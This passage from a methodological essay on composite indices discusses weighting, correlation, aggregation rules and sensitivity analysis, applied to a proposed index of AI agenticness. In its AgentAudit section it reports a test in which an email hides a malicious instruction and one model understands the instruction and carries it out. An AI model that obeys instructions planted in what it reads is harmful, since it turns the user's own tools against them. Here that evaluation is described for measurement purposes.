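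With 100 respondents in a group, the share choosing A would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and halving that would take about 400 respondents. A public survey can easily reach 400, but a survey of safety researchers might not, so each researcher should answer more pairs. The builder should publish the spread of answers within each group as well as the average, and calculate a separate ranking with each group's weights. If the safety researchers' weights and the developers' weights rank two systems in opposite orders, the index should show both orders.

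## When components are correlated

A survey like this one can establish how much generality should make up for a loss of autonomy, but not how much each dimension affects the ranking, because that also depends on how widely systems differ on the dimension and which dimensions rise together. If systems that score high on autonomy almost always score high on goal complexity too, those two dimensions together dominate the ranking even when all the weights are equal.

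### Equal weights, unequal influence

Suppose an index averages autonomy, goal complexity and generality, each converted to z-scores so that its variance is 1. Autonomy and goal complexity have a correlation of 0.9, and generality is uncorrelated with both. The sum of the three has a variance of 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 4.8. Autonomy's covariance with the sum is 1 + 0.9 + 0 = 1.9, so its squared correlation with the index is 1.9² / 4.8 = 0.75, and the same is true of goal complexity. Generality's squared correlation is 1² / 4.8 = 0.21, less than a third as much.

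*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives a similar example of a dean who rates professors by giving equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, the squared correlation with the total is 0.66 for each of them and 0.23 for publications. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as research.

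Unequal variances have a similar effect. If the three indicators are uncorrelated but publications have a variance of 7 and the others 1, the squared correlation with the index is 0.78 for publications and 0.11 for each of the others. Converting to z-scores removes this problem. Min–max scaling doesn't, because two indicators can both run from 0 to 1 and still have very different variances.

### The main effect

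The squared correlation is a special case of what Paruolo and colleagues call the main effect. Karl Pearson introduced it in 1905 as the correlation ratio:

main effect of x = Var(E[y | x]) / Var(y)

Here y is the index, x is one indicator, and E[y | x] is the average index score among units with a given value of x. To estimate the main effect, a statistician plots the index against the indicator, fits a smooth curve through the points, and divides the variance of the curve's height by the variance of the index. If the curve is a straight line, the result is the squared correlation between the index and the indicator.

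An indicator's main effect is the share of the index's variance that would vanish, on average, if the indicator were the same for every system. In the example, fixing autonomy would remove 75% of the variance, because goal complexity would then hardly vary either. The three main effects add up to 1.71, more than 1, because those of autonomy and goal complexity both include the variation the two share.

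Paruolo and colleagues calculated main effects for six published indices. These are some of the results:

| Index | Component | Weight | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDI 2009 | Life expectancy | 33% | 0.80 |
| HDI 2009 | Adult literacy | 22% | 0.78 |
| HDI 2009 | School enrollment | 11% | 0.81 |
| HDI 2009 | GDP per head | 33% | 0.84 |
| *Times Higher Education* university ranking 2008 | Academics' opinions | 40% | 0.81 |
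| *Times Higher Education* university ranking 2008 | Employers' opinions | 10% | 0.54 |
| *Times Higher Education* university ranking 2008 | Staff–student ratio | 20% | 0.21 |
| Sustainable Society Index | Sustainable use of resources | 29% | 0.64 |
| Sustainable Society Index | Sustainable world | 29% | 0.06 |

In the 2009 HDI, school enrollment had a third of the weight of income but almost the same main effect. The correlations between the four indicators ranged from 0.70 to 0.81, so each ranked countries much as the whole index did. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such a case "little more than cosmetic." In the university ranking, employers' opinions had half the weight of the staff–student ratio but more than twice the main effect, probably because employers and academics admire the same universities. In the Sustainable Society Index, by contrast, some components are negatively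 correlated, so they partly cancel out, and one of the two components with the largest weight had almost no influence.

Weights and influence can also match. The 2010 HDI gave its three dimensions equal weights, and their main effects were 0.84, 0.87 and 0.90.

Main effects seem unlikely to help a country decide what to improve, though Paruolo and colleagues suggest they could. If a country raised only its school enrollment, the 11% weight would determine how much its score rose, however closely enrollment tracks the HDI across countries, because the main effect only describes differences among the countries on the list.

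### Adjusting the weights to the intended influence

A builder who wants the three dimensions in the example to have equal influence can work backward from the correlations. If all the relationships are straight lines, Paruolo and colleagues show that exactly one set of weights gives the intended ratios of influence:

weights = Σ⁻¹g / (sum of the entries of Σ⁻¹g)

Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances, and g contains the square roots of the intended relative main effects, adjusted for any differences in variance. If the components are z-scores and are meant to have equal influence, every entry of g is 1, so the weights are proportional to the row sums of the inverse correlation matrix. In the example, the row sums are 1/1.9 = 0.526 for autonomy and for goal complexity, and 1 for generality. Scaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.26, 0.26 and 0.49, which make all three main effects 0.49.

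Under equal weights, a gain of one standard deviation in generality offset a loss of one standard deviation in autonomy, but after the correction it offsets a loss of 1.9. A builder who chose equal weights because a one-for-one trade-off seemed right can't keep that trade-off and also give the components equal influence.

Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, extend the method by splitting each main effect into a part that comes from the indicator itself and a part that comes from its overlap with the others. To find the indicator's own part, they predict the indicator from all the others and measure how much of the index's variance the prediction errors account for. In the three-indicator example, only 0.04 of autonomy's 0.75 is its own and 0.71 is overlap, while all of generality's 0.21 is its own. When overlap accounts for nearly all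 of an indicator's influence, changing its weight may hardly affect the results.

Their other extension handles curved relationships, for which no formula gives the weights. A computer instead searches for the weights that bring each indicator's share of the total influence as close as possible to its intended share. Becker and colleagues tried this on the Resource Governance Index, which rates how openly 58 countries manage their oil, gas and mining:

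| Component | Original weight and intended share | Actual share of influence | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional and legal setting | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Reporting practices | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| Safeguards and quality controls | 0.20 | 0.28 | −0.46 |
| Enabling environment | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

No one could publish an index with these weights, because a country that improved its safeguards would lose points. When Becker and colleagues allowed only positive weights, the search put nearly all the weight on reporting practices and still missed the target. Paruolo and colleagues also needed negative weights for four of the five indices on which they tried their formula, including the 2009 HDI.

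The search for weights works better when the components overlap little. The Water Retention Index, which rates how well European landscapes hold water, has five weakly correlated indicators. When they were weighted equally, the slope of the land had about three times the influence of groundwater. Weights between 0.10 and 0.29 gave all five equal influence. Becker and colleagues advise against applying such weights blindly, but recommend using them to check how far the original weights are from their intended effect.

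### Whether the HDI adds anything to income

If components are highly correlated, one of them might give nearly the same ranking as the whole index. UNDP introduced the HDI in 1990 and claimed that it ranked countries very differently from income per head. A year later, the economist Mark McGillivray compared the two for 119 countries. McGillivray and Noorbakhsh (2004) report in *Composite Indices of Human Well-being* that he found a correlation of 0.859 between the HDI and the logarithm of income, and a rank correlation of 0.889. McGillivray concluded that the HDI was redundant for many groups of countries because it added little information to income.

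Later work with Howard White set thresholds for redundancy at correlations of 0.70 and 0.90, and found the HDI redundant by both. But McGillivray, Noorbakhsh and Gwynne concede in *Methodological Issues in the Construction of Composite Indices* that nobody has a principled reason for choosing either number. Highly correlated rankings can also differ substantially. With 119 countries, a rank correlation of 0.889 means that a country's two ranks typically differ by about 16 places (the root-mean-square difference), which is enough to matter to its government.

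McGillivray and Noorbakhsh also recalculated the 2002 HDI with 12 other sets of weights. Some gave a dimension no weight and others gave one dimension 80%, yet every version had a correlation of at least 0.93 with the original. Cahill (2005) obtained similar results in *Is the Human Development Index Redundant?* and offered two interpretations, that the HDI is robust to the choice of weights or that it is largely redundant. These can both be true, because correlated components make the weights matter less and also make each component easier to replace. If an agenticness index barely changed under different weights, its builder would need to check whether its components were redundant before presenting this as a strength.

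The best defense of the HDI is that it exists to draw attention to health and schooling. McGillivray and Noorbakhsh accept that statistical redundancy matters much less if that is the purpose. An index of income alone would rank many countries similarly, but it would give a finance minister no reason to build schools.

### Six governance indicators or one

Researchers disagree about whether the six Worldwide Governance Indicators measure different things. Langbein and Knack tested two explanations for the correlations between the six scores and concluded that all six appear to measure the same broad concept. The first explanation is that some dimensions cause others, so that a lack of democratic accountability, for example, leads to corruption. The second is that a single unobserved factor, good government, drives all six. The first principal component accounted for much of the variation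 in the scores, which fits the single-factor explanation, but the causal model also fitted the data well.

The indicators' builders, Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi, replied in *Response to "The Worldwide Governance Indicators: Six, One, or None"* (2010) that neither result added anything to a table of correlations. They compare the argument to a study of education and earnings, which are correlated, perhaps because education raises earnings and perhaps because able people get more of both. The correlation can't show which explanation is right, and nobody would conclude from it that years of schooling fail to measure education.

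A high correlation between the six governance measures doesn't make them invalid, but a donor who wants to know whether a country's problem is corruption or weak courts needs evidence that they are distinct. That evidence could come from a country that reformed its courts without tackling bribery, if its rule-of-law score rose while its corruption score stayed the same. Similar evidence would be easier to collect for an agenticness index, because a tester can give a system new permissions and score it again the same day.

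### The general axis in AI benchmark scores

Scores on AI benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, overlap much as the HDI's components do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted one capability number per model to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, this formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average. Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully describe a model, and their prediction errors support this. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some Gemini models did the reverse.

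In late 2025, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, published *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which uses principal component analysis to look for further dimensions. The first component captured about half of the variance and gave positive weights of similar size to tests of science, mathematics, programming and games. The second was only borderline when compared with random data. It gave high weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The title refers to this second component, because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude.

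That second component is the best evidence in these data that agentic skill is partly separate from general capability, but the evidence is weak. Epoch AI filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have strengthened some patterns and blurred others. The component may also reflect one company's priorities more than a lasting division between kinds of skill.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general axis. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world. If that is right, the correlation between abilities could weaken whenever developers start to specialize, and an index that had dropped a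 dimension because of that correlation would miss the change.

### Whether agenticness would restate capability

Ho and colleagues found that their capability score predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon with an R² of 0.85. A builder who used the time horizon to measure goal complexity would therefore be measuring something close to general capability. Test-based indicators of autonomy, such as the share of tasks a system finishes without help, would probably also track general capability, since more capable systems get stuck less often.

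Efficacy and autonomy also depend on the tools and approval settings people choose for a deployment, so they can change while capability stays the same. The dimensions may still rise together across the market, because companies have more reason to give tools and permissions to models that can use them well.

Averaging makes the overlap with capability stronger. Suppose each of the four dimensions has a correlation of 0.8 with general capability, and the dimensions have nothing else in common. Capability then accounts for 64% of the variance of each dimension but 88% of the variance of their average, because the parts specific to each dimension partly cancel out. If efficacy depended only on permissions and were unrelated to the other three, capability's share of the average's variance would fall to 73%. An index can therefore measure mostly capability even when capability leaves much of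 each dimension unexplained.

In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings of four systems, efficacy and goal complexity have a correlation of 0.94. If the index is the plain average of a system's levels on the four dimensions, its squared correlation is 0.98 with goal complexity, 0.96 with efficacy, 0.30 with generality and 0.27 with autonomy. Equal weights would thus give the least influence to autonomy, which appears in some form on every list of dimensions. Four systems are far too few to show that this holds in general.

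### Correlations depend on the sample

Dropping one system from those ratings changes the picture completely:

| Systems included | Autonomy and efficacy | Efficacy and goal complexity | Goal complexity and generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Without AlphaGo | 1.00 | 0.87 | −0.50 |
| Without Waymo | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

A larger sample would be more stable, but its correlations would still depend on which systems the builder included, mainly because systems differ in age. Suppose autonomy and generality are unrelated within each of two generations of systems, and the newer generation averages four within-generation standard deviations higher on both. In a sample with equal numbers from each generation, the correlation is 0.80. It comes entirely from the gap between generations, so it provides no information about how two current products differ.

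Benchmark data show the same effect. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analyzed four tests covering general knowledge, arithmetic, advanced mathematics and programming. The first principal component explained 93% of the variance among 22 models of different ages, and 81% after Krakauer removed the trend over time. Its share was 92% among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% among four released from September 2024 onward. Krakauer interprets the decline as a sign that models are specializing. That may be true, but four models are too few to establish it, and Krakauer calls the small-sample results provisional.

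Krakauer also subtracted the general component from the scores on five tests and found that the remainders were mostly negatively correlated with each other, with an average correlation of −0.24. This is weak evidence of specialization, because the subtraction by itself produces an average of about −0.25 when the five tests contribute about equally to the component.

In Epoch AI's benchmark data, the median rank correlation is 0.79 between tests in the same field and 0.68 between tests in different fields. Benchmarks covering many years tend to show higher correlations, according to the accompanying notes. METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings are more likely to differ from those of other tests.

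Countries don't come in generations, but the HDI's correlations also depend on the group. McGillivray and Noorbakhsh calculated them separately for UNDP's high, medium and low categories:

| Countries | Health and education | Health and income | Education and income |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| High HDI | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Medium HDI | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Low HDI | 0.06 | 0.39 | −0.04 |

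On these figures, income is a fair substitute for the HDI when comparing Norway with Niger but a poor one when comparing Niger with Mali. The lower correlations within categories are partly an artifact of UNDP sorting countries into those categories by their HDI. A country with good health can be in the low category only if it does badly on education or income.

A builder should therefore calculate correlations on the systems that users will compare. For example, a correlation from a sample that includes GPT-2 is no use to a regulator deciding which of this year's products need a license.

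### What to do about overlap

One remedy is to drop or down-weight indicators that overlap. This avoids counting the same thing twice, and dropping indicators also saves the money spent collecting and checking them. Becker and colleagues suggest that the Resource Governance Index could drop three of its four components, because they are correlated with the fourth, reporting practices, which already captures their information.

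Their own results count against this. When nearly all the weight moved to reporting practices, South Africa fell 31 places out of 58 and Algeria rose 18. The other components evidently held information about those two countries that reporting practices did not. In a formative index, where the components make up the thing measured, such exceptions are a reason to keep a component. For example, a regulator would want an agenticness index to identify an agent with modest skills and unrestricted access to a payment system. An index that had dropped efficacy because it usually correlates with goal complexity would miss that agent.

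Weights based on correlations also share two drawbacks with principal component analysis and CRITIC. They change when the sample does, and a high correlation can justify either a high weight or a low one. According to McGillivray and Noorbakhsh, Hicks and Streeten raised the second objection against an early UN development index that gave more weight to highly correlated components.

The better course depends on why two indicators overlap. If both measure the same dimension, the builder should average them before weighting the dimensions. Suppose the two correlated indicators in the three-indicator example both measured autonomy and the third measured generality. Averaging the first two and then giving each dimension half the weight produces indicator weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, almost the same as the 0.26, 0.26 and 0.49 from the formula. The weights from averaging depend on how the dimensions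 are defined, so they stay the same when the sample changes.

If the overlapping indicators belong to different dimensions, such as autonomy and goal complexity, the builder should keep both, choose weights that express acceptable trade-offs, and publish the main effects beside the weights. Readers could then see, for example, that a dimension with 25% of the weight has little influence on the ranking. The builder should also compare the index with a general capability score and list the systems that depart most from the usual relationship between the two. A more direct check would be to score the same model in two deployments, one with no tools and one with broad permissions. Capability is the same in both, so if the scores hardly differ, the index is measuring little besides the model.

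## Combining the dimensions into one number

After setting the weights, the builder must choose a formula for combining the dimensions, and averaging is only one option. Formulas differ mainly in how much compensation they allow, which is how far a high level on one dimension makes up for a low level on another. The rate at which one dimension trades off against another can be the same for every system or depend on the system's levels, and some formulas allow no trade-off.

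### Four rules

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3 for autonomy, 3 for efficacy, 4 for goal complexity and 3 for generality. Suppose its generality fell to 2. With equal weights, the autonomy it would need to make up for the loss depends on the rule:

| Rule | Formula | Autonomy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) / 4 | 4 |
| Geometric mean | (x₁ × x₂ × x₃ × x₄)^(1/4) | 4.5 |
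| Minimum | The lowest of x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ | No amount is enough |
| Pairwise majority | Systems beaten minus systems lost to | Anything above 3 |

Under the arithmetic mean, gaining a level on one dimension always offsets losing a level on another. The geometric mean depends on proportional changes, so losing a level lowers the score more when the level is already low. If Waymo's car dropped from 2 to 1 on generality, its autonomy would have to double from 4 to 8 to keep the same score, and the scale doesn't go that high.

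These two means and the minimum all belong to one family, the power means:

M = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + x₃^p + x₄^p) / 4)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls toward minus infinity it approaches the minimum. The elasticity of substitution, economists' measure of how easily one component can replace another, is 1 / (1 − p) here. It is infinite for the arithmetic mean, 1 for the geometric mean and 0 for the minimum.

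The pairwise-majority rule comes from the theory of elections and treats each dimension as a voter. One system beats another if it scores higher on more dimensions than it scores lower on. A system that beats all the others is called a Condorcet winner, and Copeland's method ranks systems by their wins minus their losses. These methods ignore the size of every gap, so small leads on two dimensions outweigh a large deficit on one. They are often described as non-compensatory, which is therefore only partly right.

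### The four systems under each rule

The figures below are new calculations from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings, with each dimension weighted equally. The harmonic mean is the power mean with p = −1.

| Rule | Waymo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ChatGPT-3.5 | AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 3.50 | 3.25 | 2.50 | 1.75 |
| Geometric mean | 3.36 | 3.22 | 2.45 | 1.57 |
| Harmonic mean | 3.20 | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.41 |
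| Minimum | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Copeland score | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |

The arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and Copeland's method all give the same order, with Waymo's car ahead of Claude. The minimum rule puts Claude first, because the car scores 2 for generality and Claude scores at least 3 on every dimension. It also ties the car with ChatGPT-3.5, although the car is two levels higher on both autonomy and efficacy. Claude and the car tie at the harmonic mean, so Claude leads only if the builder restricts compensation even further, well beyond the geometric mean.

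In a larger comparison, da Silva Vieira and colleagues applied 13 methods to ten invented countries scored on two environmental and three social measures. Three countries with fairly even scores moved by two places at most. The ranking by arithmetic mean correlated at 0.90 with the ranking by geometric mean, 0.75 with the minimum rule and 0.60 with PROMETHEE, which compares countries in pairs. One country had perfect environmental scores and zeros for life expectancy, education and income. It came last under the arithmetic mean but fifth under PROMETHEE, because it beat most of the others on the environmental measures, which carried half the weight. The researchers designed the countries to show extreme trade-offs, so these shifts are probably larger than real data would produce.

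### What each rule assumes about the levels

Copeland's method needs the least from the ratings. It uses only the order of systems within each dimension, which is all that an ordinal scale provides. But the majority can go round in a circle. Take three systems with the same efficacy:

| | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Y | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Z | 2 | 4 | 3 |

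X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two dimensions to one, so all three have a Copeland score of 0. The scores also depend on which other systems are on the list. If the builder added three agents, each rated 2, 2, 5 and 3 (in the order of the original table), they would all tie with Waymo's car and lose to Claude, which would move Claude into first place.

The minimum rule doesn't need equal steps between levels, but a 3 on one dimension has to mean as much as a 3 on another. The definitions don't establish this. A builder might decide that mastering a set of closely related tasks, level 2 on generality, is as advanced as level 4 on autonomy. The car's weakest dimension would then count as a 4, and the car would rank above Claude.

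The arithmetic mean requires steps to be equal in size, but it doesn't matter where each scale starts, because adding a constant to every system's generality score leaves the order unchanged. Rescaling a dimension, for example by raising its upper goalpost, doesn't change the geometric mean's rankings. In *Measuring Wellbeing*, Klugman and Kovacevic (2011) consider this an advantage over the arithmetic mean. But the geometric mean needs a meaningful zero. Suppose the builder thinks that a system with a single skill has no generality, and subtracts 1 from every generality score so that level 1 becomes 0. Under the geometric mean, AlphaGo's total then drops to 0 and Claude leads Waymo's car by 2.91 to 2.83, while the car still leads under the arithmetic mean.

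Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definitions give some support for leaving the zeros unchanged. Under these definitions, something that has no goals or cannot affect an environment is not an agent, so a total of 0 would be right for it. But AlphaGo has goals and can affect an environment, so a total of 0 would be wrong for it.

Replacing a zero with a small number is a poor solution. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, says UNDP did this in its Gender Inequality Index, which also uses geometric means. UNDP recorded countries with no women in parliament as having 0.1%, and Anand asks why it did not choose 0.01%. In a geometric mean of four equally weighted dimensions, switching from 0.1% to 0.01% would cut the total by 44%.

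### The HDI's change of formula in 2010

UNDP faced the same choice for the Human Development Index. Until 2010 the index was the arithmetic mean of the health, education and income scores. That year UNDP switched to the geometric mean, which Herrero, Martínez and Villar (2010) had proposed in *Improving the Measurement of Human Development*, a research paper for UNDP. In its 2010 report, UNDP explained that there was "no longer perfect substitutability across dimensions" and that the new formula captured how well rounded a country's performance was.

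To explain the reasoning, Rodríguez, then head of research at UNDP's Human Development Report Office, imagines a country that has just suffered an HIV epidemic in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. The country should give health a higher priority than before, but under the arithmetic mean, a year of life expectancy adds the same amount to the index however low life expectancy has fallen.

In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), Martin Ravallion, then director of the World Bank's research group, objected to the trade-offs that came with the change. Any index that combines income and life expectancy implies a price for a year of life, which is the extra annual income per person needed to keep the score constant if life expectancy falls by a year. Ravallion calculated this price for each country. It was $0.51 in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the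 richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's annual income by $0.52 per person but cut life expectancy by a year would therefore have increased the country's score.

The size of the effect follows from the two formulas. With income Y, life expectancy L and the goalposts of 2010, the price of a year of life is

- arithmetic mean: Y × ln(108,211 / 163) / (83.2 − 20), or about 10% of income in every country
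- geometric mean: Y × ln(Y / 163) / (L − 20)

Zimbabwe's income was $176 per head and its life expectancy was about 47. The arithmetic mean would have implied a price of about $18 for an extra year of life expectancy, while the geometric mean gives about $0.50, close to Ravallion's figure. The geometric mean gives a lower price whenever a country's income score is below its health score. Ravallion found that switching to it lowered the price in all but eight of 169 countries.

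Rodríguez replied that the HDI measures capabilities, the conditions people have for building a life they value, and that nobody should read it as putting a price on anything. Income adds very little to capabilities in rich countries, so it takes a great deal of income there to match a year of life. On this view, that explains the 17,000-fold gap between the richest country and the poorest. Rodríguez also complained that the critics had offered no ethical principle of their own.

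In a rejoinder, *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion (2010) called this inconsistent, because UNDP had changed the formula out of dislike for the old trade-offs and so could hardly dismiss the new ones as irrelevant. Ravallion also denied that the treatment of income explained the result, and the formulas confirm this. The old index already used the logarithm of income. With the arithmetic mean, the gap in prices would have equaled the 460-fold gap in incomes. The geometric mean made the gap in prices about 37 times larger.

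Ravallion has the stronger argument in this exchange, but UNDP wanted the property he objected to. The geometric mean gives priority to whichever score is lowest. That is health in Rodríguez's example, but in Zimbabwe it was income, with a score of about 0.01 against 0.43 for health. The formula therefore shifted priority away from longer lives, and raising Zimbabwe's life expectancy could barely raise its index. Anand repeats Ravallion's calculation that, if nothing else changed, Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to catch up with the next-lowest country, the Democratic Republic of Congo.

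UNDP's choice of goalposts made the problem worse. It had set the lower goalpost for income at $163, which was Zimbabwe's own income in 2008, so the country's income score was close to zero. Klugman and Kovacevic, both of the Human Development Report Office, describe the lower goalposts as subsistence levels, below which they would not expect a society to survive. With the $100 goalpost that UNDP uses now, and ignoring price changes since then, a year of life in Zimbabwe would have been worth about $3.70, seven times as much but still far below the $18 implied by the arithmetic mean.

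Anand recommends going back to the arithmetic mean, arguing that an extra year of life should add the same amount to the index in every country. Ravallion preferred Satya Chakravarty's index, which applies diminishing returns to each dimension separately and then adds the results. In *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, Zambrano (2017) finds that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but produce less sensible rankings.

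*Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index* reports that the competing HDI formulas largely agree on the order of countries. Rodríguez calculated that sub-Saharan Africa's average HDI was 62.3% of the world average under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old one. A builder who checked only the ranking would have missed the change in the implied price of a year of life. An agenticness index needs checks on both its rankings and the trade-offs between its dimensions, particularly if companies will adjust their products to change their scores.

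### Caps and gates

Some index builders keep a weighted average but add a rule for severe failures. A gate excludes any system that misses a requirement, as the AI Agent Index does with its entry criteria. A cap keeps such a system in the ranking but limits its total score.

*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026), a project of India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, combines a weighted average with a cap. It scores the record of what an AI agent did during a task on ten components, each from 0 to 100, and averages the scores with weights from 0.06 to 0.15. If security, tool faithfulness (whether the agent reports its tools' results accurately) or execution integrity (whether it keeps to the expected course of action) scores 29.9 or less, the total cannot exceed 30.

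The cap is there because those three components have low weights. Security counts for 8%, so without the cap an agent with 0 for security and 100 for everything else would score 92. The drawback is that the total jumps at the threshold. If the same agent's security score rose from 29.9 to 30, its total would go from 30 to 94.4, even though that change in security is far smaller than any judge could reliably detect.

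A cap also removes most of the ranking among the systems it applies to. Suppose three agents fail on security and have weighted averages of 90, 50 and 20. Under a cap of 30, their totals become 30, 30 and 20. The first two are tied, and both rank below an agent with no critical failure and an average of 31. The third still ranks below them because its average was already under the cap and doesn't change.

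Nag and colleagues' results for five models show this happening. In one task, an email contains a hidden malicious instruction:

| Model | Total on the email task | Mean over nine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91 | 95.1 |
| GPT-5 | 30 | 80.6 |
| Sarvam 105B | 30 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47 | 45.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 | 22.6 |

The cap applied to GPT-5 and Sarvam 105B, which therefore tie and rank below Llama 3.3 70B. Their averages before the cap could have been from 30 to about 95. The cap also applied to GPT-5 on a task that tests resistance to jailbreaking, meaning attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Without the cap, GPT-5's mean over the nine tasks could have been as high as about 95, level with Claude Sonnet 5, so the cap may account for nearly all of the gap between the two leading models.

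Averaging over tasks then allows compensation again. GPT-5 had a critical failure on two of the nine tasks and still came a clear second, because its high scores on the other seven made up for them. A builder who wants critical failures to limit the final score also has to apply the cap after averaging the tasks.

The choice of trigger for the cap also matters. The cap depends on three component scores, not on the separate classification that Nag and colleagues give each model's behavior. On the email task, they classified Claude Sonnet 5 as understanding a malicious instruction and carrying it out, yet it scored 91. They classified GPT-5 as avoiding harm only because it failed at the task, and it scored 30. The scores came from a single run per task, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged every model, including itself.

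To cap scores without creating ties, a builder could multiply each capped system's average by 0.3. The three agents with averages of 90, 50 and 20 would then score 27, 15 and 6, all below 30 and in the same order.

A cap is less useful in an agenticness index, because a low level is not a failure. A rule that lowered the score of Waymo's car for its low generality would imply that narrow systems cannot be very agentic. The definitions support only a gate at zero, for systems that pursue no goal or cannot affect anything. For other systems, the arithmetic mean and its trade-offs are the easiest to explain. The builder should print each system's lowest level next to its mean, so that readers can see when a high mean depends on only some dimensions.

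## Testing how far a ranking depends on the builder's choices

The builder of an index chooses indicators, a way to fill in missing data, a scale, weights and a formula, and another competent builder could have chosen differently at every step. Most of the examples so far have changed one choice at a time, which can miss a good deal because the effect of one choice often depends on another. *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment* (Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola, 2005) proposed two linked procedures for builders to run while they are still constructing an index. Uncertainty analysis measures how widely scores and ranks spread when the choices vary, and sensitivity analysis identifies which choices cause the spread.

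### Recomputing the index many times

An uncertainty analysis has five steps:

1. List the choices that a reasonable builder could dispute.
2. Give each choice a set of alternatives, or a range, and decide how likely each alternative is.
3. Pick one alternative for every choice at random and recompute the index.
4. Repeat this thousands of times.
5. Report an interval of ranks for each unit, for example the range that contains 90% of its results, and the average shift in rank across all units.

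The average shift summarizes a whole ranking in one number:

average shift = (1 / M) × sum of |original rank − new rank| over all M units

The OECD Handbook runs this procedure on the Technology Achievement Index, using 23 countries and these alternatives:

| Choice | Alternatives |
|---|---|
| Normalization | Min–max, z-scores or raw values |
| Indicators | All eight, or any one left out |
| Aggregation | Arithmetic mean, geometric mean or a pairwise-majority rule |
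| Weighting method | Budget allocation, analytic hierarchy process or benefit of the doubt |
| Expert | The weights of any one of 20 experts |

The average shift was almost three places. Shuffling the 23 countries at random would have produced an average shift of about 7.7 places, so these choices moved countries more than a third as far as a random shuffle would. In a few draws that used the pairwise rule, the average shift reached nine places. Leaders and laggards stayed recognizable, but countries in the middle moved a lot. The Handbook concludes that if experts really disagree this much about how to build the index, it is not a robust measure of technology achievement.

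A second run covered 72 countries and used the arithmetic mean throughout. The ranking was much more stable, and the Handbook recommends that builders agree on the aggregation rule first. That is good advice if they have a reason for the rule, such as a decision that strength in one dimension should make up for weakness in another. But the intervals in the second run are narrower because the analysts no longer varied the aggregation rule, so builders should tell readers which choices they held fixed.

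The result of the test also depends on how the builder draws random weights. If every possible set of weights is equally likely, one dimension gets more than half the total weight in 50% of draws with four dimensions, but in only 2% of draws with ten. An index with many dimensions can therefore look stable because most of the random weights were close to equal.

### Finding the choice that causes the spread

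Let Y be the result of interest, such as one system's rank or the average shift, and let X be one of the builder's choices. Sensitivity analysis calculates two numbers for each choice:

first-order index = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

total-effect index = E(Var[Y | all choices except X]) / Var(Y)

The first-order index has the same formula as the main effect of an indicator, with a construction choice X in place of the indicator. It is the share of the variance in Y that would disappear, on average, if the builder fixed X and left the other choices open. The total-effect index is the share that would remain if the builder fixed every choice except X. It includes X's interactions, the effects X has only in combination with other choices.

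Suppose a system's rank depends on two choices with two equally likely options each:

| | Equal weights | Expert weights |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 6th | 6th |
| Geometric mean | 6th | 14th |

The average rank is 8 and the variance is 12. With the formula fixed, the average rank is 6 or 10, depending on the formula. These two averages have a variance of 4, so the formula's first-order index is 4/12, or 0.33. The weights have the same first-order index. The remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction between the formula and the weights, which counts toward both total-effect indices, so each is 0.67. A builder who started from the arithmetic mean with equal weights and changed one choice at a time would see no change in the rank.

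The OECD Handbook's results for the average shift show that such interactions can be large:

| Choice | First-order index | Total-effect index |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | 0.245 | 0.425 |
| Leaving out an indicator | 0.148 | 0.435 |
| Expert | 0.068 | 0.402 |
| Weighting method | 0.038 | 0.327 |
| Normalization | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Sum | 0.499 | 1.597 |

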